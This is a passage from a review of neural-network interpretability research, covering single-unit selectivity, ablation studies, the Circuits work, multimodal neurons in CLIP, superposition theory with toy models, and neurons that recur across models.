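| V1, bottom 5% | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

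V1 descriptions were mostly about edges and their orientation and spacing, as expected from decades of earlier work. V4 descriptions combined shape, colour and texture, for example a glossy, eye-like form with a bright highlight.

Lad and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions preserve relations between neurons. They computed how similar each pair of neurons was, once from neural responses and once from the descriptions, and correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1, far above chance but well short of a full account of the population. When they instead computed similarity from the twins' responses to pictures generated from the descriptions, the correlation with the original similarities rose to 0.49 in V4 but only to 0.25 in V1.

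These numbers support short descriptions of what drives a neuron to its extremes, but not of its whole tuning curve. A neuron could pass the test and still respond moderately to many other things. The researchers also kept only neurons that the twins predicted well, 84% of those recorded in V1 but only 52% in V4, so the count excludes the cells that are hardest to model. Every test ran on the twins, and nobody has yet shown the generated pictures to the monkeys.

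## Reading and ablating single units in image networks, 2013 to 2021

Researchers who study artificial networks can directly record every unit's response to as many images as they like, change any activation, and run the same image again. Networks that classify photographs became the main test case in the 2010s, partly because anyone can look at the images that activate a unit most and guess what they have in common. Most were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Each filter produces a map with one activation per position, and researchers usually count the whole map as one unit.

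Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, doubted that single units deserved special attention. The usual method is to find the images x with the largest φ(x) · e, where φ(x) is a layer's activations on x and e is the axis of one unit. Szegedy and colleagues did this, then replaced e with a random direction v. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one unit picked out 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a round stroke at the bottom, while a random direction picked out 2s with a loop at the lower left. They got similar results with AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They concluded that the meaning lies in the activation space as a whole, and that units are no better than random directions for inspecting it.

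Szegedy and colleagues judged coherence by eye, from a handful of images per direction. A direction's top images can look coherent even when it also responds strongly to other kinds of image. Suppose two units have activations near (3, 1) for images of the digit 6 and near (1, 3) for images of the digit 2. The direction (0.6, 0.8) then gives 3.0 for the 2s and 2.6 for the 6s. Its top ten images will probably all be 2s, and an observer would call it a detector for 2s, although it responds almost as strongly to 6s. The second unit alone gives 3 for the 2s and only 1 for the 6s. They acknowledged that their analysis did not explain how a direction behaves on the rest of its inputs.

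### Counting the units that match a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced visual inspection with a score. They assembled a set of images in which people had labelled about 1,200 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. For each unit they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset. They enlarged the unit's map to the size of the image, kept the region above the threshold, and compared it with the labelled region for each concept:

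IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

IoU stands for intersection over union, both counted in pixels across the whole dataset. If a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 1,500, and 200 pixels are in both, the IoU is 200 / 2,300, or 0.087. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04, so this unit would count as a lamp detector if no other concept had a higher IoU.

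That threshold is low. With only 100 shared pixels, a tenth of the unit's region, the lamp unit would still pass at 0.042. A low threshold is partly unavoidable, because a unit that may highlight only 0.5% of positions can't cover a concept that fills much of the dataset. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. They also asked people whether the labels fit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, people could interpret 194 of 256 units. They judged the automatic label descriptive for 71% of those units, and labels written by people descriptive for 91%. In the first layer, where the dataset had few suitable concepts, the figures were 37% for automatic labels and 82% for labels written by people.

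"Network Dissection" compared units with other directions by randomly rotating the activations of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. After the rotation, 80% fewer distinct concepts had a matching unit. Smaller rotations reduced the number by less. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the network's accuracy stays exactly the same, which shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee readable units.

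This need not contradict Szegedy and colleagues, although it appears to, because the two tests measure different things. Ten similar images are enough to make a direction look meaningful by eye, while the IoU also falls if the direction responds to anything else or misses the concept in other images. A fifth of the count also survived the rotation, so some random directions do match concepts. The rotation experiment is better evidence on whether the axes are special, because it compares counts made with the same rule before and after rotation. Its main weakness is the fixed list of concepts. A unit that tracks something nobody labelled scores badly, although this applies to rotated directions too.

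Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each unit's activations during training, also reduced the number of detectors considerably, while accuracy stayed about the same (50.5% against 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspected that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily as it learns. Tripling the last convolutional layer to 768 units, with some changes to the layers after it, produced many more detectors. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. So a shortage of units may explain some, but apparently not all, of the missing detectors.

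A unit's match with a concept is only a correlation, so *Network Dissection* didn't establish that the network uses its lamp unit to recognise rooms with lamps. Later work on image generators came closer to showing causation. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), users changed trees and doors in a generated picture by manipulating units. For classifiers, the argument depended on ablation.

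### Are selective units important?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

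They then set one unit at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss increased on test images. If the network relies mainly on selective units, removing them should increase the loss most. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units increased the loss no more than removing others.

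Morcos and colleagues also found that networks trained to memorise randomly shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster as units were removed than networks that had learned real patterns. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and training data, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The researchers concluded that networks that do well on new images rely little on individual units, and warned that methods based on reading highly selective units may mislead. They noted that they had measured selectivity for classes and that the result might not hold for other features.

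Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy over all classes hides large losses in single classes. One unit of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A fall of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed.

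Picking out the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the effect of any ablation. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, erased one rotated direction at a time, and again measured the drop in the worst-hit class. The drops were smaller than for real units. They also confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that selectivity predicts overall damage poorly, but showed that it predicts damage to the worst-hit class well. Both sets of measurements are right, and the two groups differ only in what they mean by an "important" unit. Damage to particular classes is more informative for a researcher who wants to know what a unit is for.

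The representation of a class still depends on a small group of units rather than a single one, much like a sparse distributed code. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing the first five units lowered accuracy by about 28 points and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, made the code less sparse. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the layer, the largest class-specific drops in accuracy shrank and fewer units matched a concept.

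### Training networks to be less selective

The ablation evidence on both sides shows only what happens when a trained network loses a unit, not whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Redundancy between units can also hide their importance. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) gives an example in which Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues when they removed one unit at a time, but selectivity looked mildly beneficial when they removed many together.

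Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, controlled selectivity during training instead. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

With a negative α, the network pays a penalty for selective units, and with a positive α it gets a reward for them. The results for ResNet18, an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, were:

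| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (normal training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as normal |

A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points of accuracy when its average selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity, by contrast, reduced accuracy even at the smallest α tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

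Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only rotated the network's selective directions away from the axes, as in the dogs-and-Tuesdays example. They searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last layers, so the penalty had removed most of the selectivity rather than moving it into combinations of units.

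The experiment is strong evidence that image classifiers don't need class-selective units, but it is less relevant to readability than the title suggests. A unit that detects curves at a certain angle would respond to objects of nearly every class and score close to 0 for class selectivity, yet a short phrase describes it. Leavitt and Morcos also show what networks can do without, which is different from showing how a normally trained network works.

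Later studies have mostly removed or stimulated groups of units, with mixed results. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle silenced the units that preferred faces, bodies, scenes or words in networks trained without labels, and silencing each group caused a different kind of recognition failure. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), pushing 15% of a model's face-selective units towards "face" made the model report faces in nearly every image, regardless of content. But *Much Easier Said Than Done* reports only small losses from removing highly selective units, and only in some cases.

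Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested whether selective units are necessary for predicting brain activity. They found units that preferred faces, bodies or scenes in 35 trained networks and compared them with brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same photographs. When they predicted activity in the brain's face, body and scene areas from a whole layer of a network, leaving out the selective units made little difference. Using only the selective units made the predictions much worse, so other units carry most of the information needed to predict these areas. Dipani and Ratan Murty did not test whether the networks rely on the selective units for their own classifications, so the finding doesn't count against Zhou and colleagues.

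Their study gives a reason to distrust the labels. A unit can qualify as "face-selective" whether it responds only to faces or just slightly but reliably more to faces than to anything else. After correction for noise, the average responses of the face areas in two people's brains had a median correlation of 0.98 across images. The correlation between the brain and the face units of the best network was lower by 0.32. Selecting units with two standard sets of test images also gave very different units in the same network. A label based on one comparison between categories may therefore reflect the test images more than the unit.

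### The Circuits programme

While the ablation dispute was about averages over hundreds of units, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI studied a few units individually in great detail. They worked on InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Their 2020 article "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" proposed that networks consist of features, which correspond to directions and often to single units, and that the weights between features form circuits that people can read like a program. Elhage and colleagues describe the most detailed of these studies as a reply to scepticism about whether interpretable neurons exist.

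The best example from Olah's team was a family of curve detectors, units that each respond to a curve at a particular angle. To check this, the team generated images that maximised each unit's activation, looked at photographs that activated it, tested it on artificial curves, and inspected the weights that built it from simpler line detectors. As they rotated a curve, one unit's activation faded and its neighbour's grew. Together the units form a population code for angle, like the four model neurons described earlier, and each unit can also be described accurately.

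Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, tried to find such shared variables automatically. They applied independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose activations are as statistically independent as possible, to the first two layers of InceptionV1. From earlier descriptions of single units, they expected seven variables: the angle, spacing and phase of edges, and four contrasts between colours. With 16 components, they found all seven in both layers, which suggests that the two levels of description agree in early vision. But they judged the match by looking at generated images while knowing what they hoped to see, and they warn of confirmation bias. They did not attempt the later layers, where the units are more varied and nobody knew which variables to expect.

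Olah's team found its best-known counterexample in one of those later layers, a unit that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The team argued that the unit wasn't detecting a visual property shared by cats and cars, because the images they generated to activate it contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bonnets, with no apparent common pattern. They took the unit as proof that polysemantic neurons exist, and as a serious obstacle to their own programme. If this unit connects to a later one, a reader can't tell from the weight alone whether the connection concerns cats or cars.

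Their other example was about how such mixing arises. One unit in a middle layer detected cars. Its incoming weights made it respond to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part, a circuit that is very easy to interpret. Its strongest outgoing connections went to several units in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, although one would expect another car unit there.

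Olah and colleagues took this to show that the mixing was in some sense deliberate. The network already had a unit for cars alone, so it could separate cars from dogs, but it still spread the car feature over units that also detected something else. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves units. Since a car and a dog rarely appear in the same place, a later layer could still distinguish them.

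### Units that respond to words and pictures

In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found units that responded to much more abstract things than a curve or a car. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider", and drawings of the comic-book hero Spider-Man. They called such units multimodal neurons and compared them with the cells that Quian Quiroga's team had found in epilepsy patients. Other units responded to particular people, emotions or parts of the world.

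At the time, this was striking evidence for the single-unit view, because training had produced a unit for a recognisable concept although nobody had designed it to. But these units were not grandmother cells either. The unit for Donald Trump also responded, more weakly, to close associates such as Mike Pence. CLIP also recognised many things through combinations of units. A classifier for piggy banks, for example, combined a unit for finance with others for toys.

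Goh and colleagues used what they had learned to make CLIP misclassify images. When they stuck a label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. They also wrote dollar signs over a photograph of a poodle, because dollar signs activate the finance unit, and CLIP classified the poodle as a piggy bank. A successful prediction of this kind is better evidence for a unit's description than a list of its top images, although it tests only strong activations.

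### Comparing units with learned directions

*Network Dissection* compared units with random directions, which left open whether directions chosen to fit the data would be easier to interpret than the units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* with 481 people recruited online, of whom 392 passed the checks for attention and understanding.

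In each trial, participants saw nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activated a unit or a learned direction, and nine contrasting images on the left. They then chose which of two new images belonged with those on the right. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Each person did 40 trials, either all with units or all with learned directions. The study covered 80 units from ResNet50, a 50-layer network, and 80 from VGG16, an older network.

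Colin and colleagues compared each unit with a learned direction. To find the direction, they took the 300 images that activated the unit most and approximated the whole layer's activations on those images as sums of ten patterns, using no negative numbers. They then chose the pattern that was most often the strongest. The directions influenced the networks' outputs at least as much as the units did.

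| Experiment | Network | Units | Learned directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, with matched topics | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, with matched topics | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Experiment II was meant to correct a flaw in earlier studies that used this task. If the images on the right all show fish and those on the left all show dogs, people can choose the new picture of a fish without noticing that the unit responds to scales. Colin and colleagues therefore picked contrasting images from the same or closely related categories. The advantage of the learned directions grew from about 5 points to about 9, although the researchers say the correction worked only partly.

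Accuracy for learned directions also increased with layer depth in both networks, with correlations of 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. This agrees with the Circuits work, in which the clean examples came from early layers and the cat-and-car unit from a late one.

The choice between units and learned directions also affected how the networks compared. People did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 with learned directions, but there was no significant difference with units. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, because its learned directions were spread over more units. On a scale from 0 (spread evenly over all units) to 1 (a single unit), the directions averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. But rotation without superposition would also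 lower the score, so the difference doesn't establish superposition.

The results support learned directions, but people were still right about units more than three-quarters of the time. The procedure somewhat favours the learned directions, since it starts from images that already activate a unit and extracts the most common pattern among them. Colin and colleagues say future work should test directions learned from a whole layer's activations. Like most studies of this kind, theirs covered only the strongest responses.

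Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, reached a similar conclusion about AlexNet with a simpler method. They used principal components, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much of the variation in the activations each accounts for. Relatively few components accounted for much of the variation and strongly affected what the network did. In a user study, people found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons. The components also did better on two measures of completeness, meaning here how accurately an explanation reflects what the network does. Circuit completeness is a different measure, where a lower number is better. Dey and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using neurons as the basis for explaining networks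 like AlexNet.

This result is consistent with the rotation experiment if AlexNet's units are easier to name than random directions but harder to name than directions fitted to the data. But principal components can't separate features in superposition, because a layer never has more principal components than units.

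## The theory of why networks mix features, from 2022

Olah's team had only a few examples, such as the unit for cats and cars, to support its idea that networks represent more features than they have units. Nobody could check the idea by counting the features in a real network, because nobody has a complete list of them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues instead trained small, artificial networks for which they could choose the features.

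### Five features in two dimensions

An input to their toy model is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze the list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then reconstruct it:

h = W x

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction, and b adds a bias to each result. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the researchers set by hand.

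A version without the ReLU always kept the m most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were active all the time. When features were rarely active, it represented more than m of them and let their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this theory, works through the smallest case. Two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂. The outputs ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h) are correct unless both features are active. Then h is 0 and the model outputs 0 for both, so the average squared error is 2p². A model that keeps one feature and always outputs 0 for the other has an average squared error of p. Sharing is therefore better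 whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.05 its error is one tenth as large.

Without the ReLU, the best readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. So a linear probe, which predicts a feature from a weighted sum of activations, can do badly on a feature that the network represents well.

With five features in two dimensions, the trained directions form a regular pentagon. The dot product of two neighbouring directions, 72 degrees apart, is 0.31. For directions 144 degrees apart it is −0.81. The ReLU removes negative overlaps, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones. If the directions have length 1, the outputs are:

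| Feature direction | Only 0° active | 0° and 72° active | 0° and 144° active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| 72° | 0 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 144° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 216° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 288° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature is reconstructed as 1 − 0.31 = 0.69, with no false signals. Two active neighbours each add 0.31 to the other, so both are reconstructed at full strength. But two active features 144 degrees apart each get 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which the ReLU turns into 0. The feature between them gets 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31, so the output contains only a feature that was absent from the input.

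Trained models make up for the shrinkage by using longer vectors. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, the model outputs exactly 1 for a feature that is active alone, and it makes errors only when several features are active. If each feature is 1 with a probability of 5% and otherwise 0, the total squared error averages about 0.03. A model that represents two features perfectly and always outputs 0 for the other three would average 0.15. If each feature is active half the time, both models average about 1.5.

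Mixing therefore helps when features rarely occur together. Dropping a feature causes error every time the feature occurs, while overlap causes error only when two features occur at once, which is far less often for rare, independent features. Elhage and colleagues also found that their models tended to put features that often occur together at right angles, and to let features that never occur together interfere, pointing in opposite directions where possible. This fits Olah's example of cars and dogs.

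*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) was more cautious about the geometry, suggesting that the pentagons and other neat shapes were probably partly a quirk of the toy model. The amount of superposition also depends on how the model is trained. Liu, Liu and Gore found in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) that they could adjust it with weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks weights during training.

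### From directions to neurons

The toy model's hidden layer has no privileged basis, so the pentagon doesn't show what single neurons do. Rotating every direction in W by the same angle leaves WᵀW unchanged, so every output stays the same. The first hidden unit might respond to the five features with strengths 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. After a 10-degree rotation, they would be 0.98, 0.14, −0.90, −0.69 and 0.47.

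Superposition means that some units must respond to more than one feature. This mixing may be spread across every unit or confined to a few, with most units representing a single feature. Superposition in one part of a network also doesn't imply superposition in another, which matters for the later claim that it is confined to the residual stream.

Elhage's team therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer. With ten features and five neurons, many neurons now each represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons represented several features, and some models had both kinds of neuron. These models were the best of 1,000 training runs for each setting, so they are better evidence of what works best for the task than of what training usually finds.

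The task also didn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer, and where possible, trained models kept their neurons in the range where ReLU has no effect. The researchers then switched to a task that does require it, computing the absolute value of each feature. Two neurons can do this exactly for one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 100 features and 40 neurons, each neuron handled a single feature when features were common and several when they were rare. In between, the neurons for the most important features tended to handle one feature each, while others handled many.

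Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. If a neuron has a weight of 1 for feature A and 0.3 for feature B, its strongest activations will nearly all involve A, and B will appear only among the weaker ones. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it most would therefore think it detects only A.

Penalizing hidden activations removed superposition from the toy models but raised their loss. This was an early hint that training can discourage networks from mixing features.

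### Dividing up limited capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated mixing as a problem of dividing up a scarce resource. They defined the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the sum runs over all features, including i. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, so the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The total capacity can never exceed the number of dimensions.

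When training has minimised the loss, moving a little capacity from one feature to another can't reduce it. A little extra capacity must therefore reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a whole dimension if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even after it had one, and gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

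Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a model that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with fewer neurons than features. The best allocation is

Cᵢ = ((k − 1) vᵢ/λ − 2) / (k − 3), for k > 3

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. Here vᵢ is the importance of feature i, k is the kurtosis of the features, and λ is a cutoff that makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. If k = 9 and λ = 1, features with an importance of 1 or more get a full dimension, those at 0.25 or below get none, and a feature at 0.625 gets half.

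If the kurtosis k is 3 or less, each feature gets either a whole dimension to itself or none. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of exactly 3. A feature that is zero 95% of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 20, so this model also favours mixing when features are rare. This is because its loss has one term for failing to represent true features and another for overlaps between them. The first has a weight of k − 1 and the second a weight of 2, so the first weight is larger when k is above 3.

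This result applies more reliably to dimensions than to neurons. The model adds up the squares of its hidden units, and rotating the units doesn't change that sum. A feature can therefore have a whole dimension to itself without having a neuron to itself, as the features for dogs and Tuesdays do after the rotation.

### When neurons are plentiful

Neurons can also become mixed when a network has enough of them to give each feature its own. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity. The random starting weights make each feature slightly stronger in some neurons than in others, and two features may favour the same neuron by chance. Training can then strengthen both connections, so the neuron ends up representing both features. The researchers found several causes of incidental polysemanticity in theory and experiment, including regularisation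 (penalties that keep weights or activations small) and noise in the neurons.

If each of 100 features settles at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about five of the 4,950 pairs of features will share a neuron, because each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. When the two features in a pair never occur together, sharing does little harm to the network's performance, so training does little to separate them. The effect should be weaker for features that often occur together. Unlike with superposition, the network could avoid this kind of mixing without more neurons, because it already has enough to give each feature its own.

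Some apparent mixing may also come from how researchers label the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies didn't check whether the inputs that make a neuron look mixed contain the same word. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a savings bank may just be responding to the word "bank".

Whittington and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a theorem about when neurons don't mix features. It covers networks in which, as in brains, firing rates can't be negative and activity uses energy. If the representation in such a network is a linear function of the underlying factors and uses as little energy as possible, each neuron will be selective for a single factor.

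If two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each vary evenly between −1 and 1, a neuron for one factor needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero. Its energy use, measured as average squared activity, is the variance plus the squared baseline, 1/3 + 1 = 1.33, or 2.67 for two such neurons. If the code is rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron carries (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and the other carries (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Both factors can push a neuron to its minimum at the same time, so each neuron needs a baseline of √2. Its average squared activity is then 1/3 + 2 = 2.33, or 4.67 for the pair. Mixing therefore uses 75% more energy without carrying any extra information.

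The argument requires that the factors can reach their extremes together. If |e₁| + |e₂| cannot exceed 1, the rotated neurons need a baseline of only 0.71, while the unrotated ones still need 1, so the mixed code needs less activity. The proof also assumes enough neurons for all the factors. Whittington and colleagues report simulations that show the same tendency in more complex networks with several layers. It is less clear how far the result applies to current language models, whose gated neurons often have negative activations.

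### Computing with mixed features

A network has to store features in a layer and combine them into new ones in later layers. Storage can take far fewer neurons than there are features. According to Shi and colleagues, if at most k features are active at once, a fixed linear readout can recover all of them with small error from a layer whose width grows roughly as k² times the logarithm of the total number of features. A more complex decoder, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations, reduces the k² to k. For a fixed k, the number of features a layer can store therefore grows exponentially with its width.

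Hänni and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied the task of computing the logical AND of every pair of input features in one layer. A single neuron can compute one AND, because ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 if A and B are both 1 and otherwise 0. With one neuron per pair, however, 100 features would require 4,950 neurons. They constructed a layer that computes many more ANDs than it has neurons, and showed that such layers can be chained to run large logical circuits, provided that few features are active at a time.

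A simple scheme shows how this is possible. Each of 2,000 neurons is connected to a random tenth of the 100 features, sums its inputs and outputs ReLU(sum − 1). About 20 neurons will be connected to both A and B. If A and B are active, all 20 output 1. If A and C are active instead, only the roughly two that are also connected to C output 1. The average over the 20 neurons is therefore 1 when "A and B" is true and about 0.1 when only A and C are active, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. Each neuron takes part in about 50 different ANDs and has no useful label of its own.

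Training can lead to something similar. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model that, after training on this task, computes each AND as a weighted sum over a large share of the neurons. The readout weights followed much the same pattern when the first layer's weights stayed frozen at random values. So a task can require a nonlinear step in every neuron, and therefore have a privileged basis, without producing neurons with meanings.

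This kind of compression has a limit. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved lower bounds on the number of neurons a network needs to compute many logical functions at once. As Shi and colleagues state the result, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs for certain families of tasks. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 100,000 outputs for 1,000 neurons. By contrast, the number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. The bound applies to networks that must be able to handle every task in the family, so a network trained on a single task could do better. Still, an estimate of how many features a model uses could be far too high if it is based on how many directions fit into the model's activation space.

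### Neurons that recur across models

The toy models predict that clean and mixed neurons can coexist, with the clean ones representing the most important features. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this prediction on real models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They looked for neurons that respond the same way in independently trained networks, which they call Rosetta Neurons. They reasoned that two networks are likely to both have a neuron dominated by the same common feature, but unlikely to mix the same minor features in the same proportions.

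To find these neurons in two language models, the researchers ran both on about 10 million tokens of the same text. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers averaged each neuron's activations over the stretches of text between token boundaries the models share. They then correlated every MLP neuron in one model with every MLP neuron in the other, and counted two neurons as a match only if each one's highest correlation was with the other. They matched image-recognition models with image generators in the same way, using 50,000 generated pictures.

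Their most tightly controlled comparison used pairs of Pythia models, which are open language models trained on identical data. The models in each pair were the same size and had been trained on the same amount of text, but started from different random weights.

| Model size (parameters) | MLP neurons | Matched neurons | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
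| 70 million | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 160 million | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The same pattern held between different families of language models with up to about 30 billion parameters, and in vision models with up to about 5 billion. The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched neurons, so the share that are matched falls by about 60%.

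Larger models offer more candidates for a match, so Dravid and colleagues checked whether the procedure alone could have produced the trend. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow consistently with size. When the researchers shuffled the text positions in one of the two models, which preserves each neuron's range of activations but breaks the correspondence between the models, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The exponent changed little when they loosened the matching rule, and growth was still sublinear when they required a match across three families of models. In the Pythia pairs, the trend barely changed after about 50 billion tokens of training.

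The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew. In language models, the researchers compared each neuron's output vector with the vector of every token in the vocabulary. The excess kurtosis of these similarities is high if the neuron mainly affects a few tokens. It rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the rest. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most and asked whether the images shared a single visual feature. The share of neurons that passed this test rose with model size among matched neurons and fell among the others. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, they had it predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both measures are rough proxies for monosemanticity, and the visual one again covers only the strongest activations.

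In larger models, more of the text that most activated matched neurons came from code and mathematics. Some of these neurons are very precise. The researchers picked a neuron that seemed to respond to JavaScript in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and used it to retrieve JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its selections that were correct with the share of JavaScript functions it found, was 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron whose top inputs also looked like JavaScript scored 0.09, close to the 0.06 expected by chance. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, setting 2,672 matched neurons (about 7% of the total) to zero damaged predictions far more than zeroing the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

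Dravid and colleagues explain these trends with a capacity model close in spirit to that of Scherlis and colleagues. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Each feature has an isolation score s, which is the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. The network maximises the sum of importance × log(1 + s), so each further improvement in a feature's isolation is worth less than the one before. The scores may add up to at most a fixed multiple of the number of neurons N. The best allocation is

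s(r) = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r below r₀, and 0 beyond it

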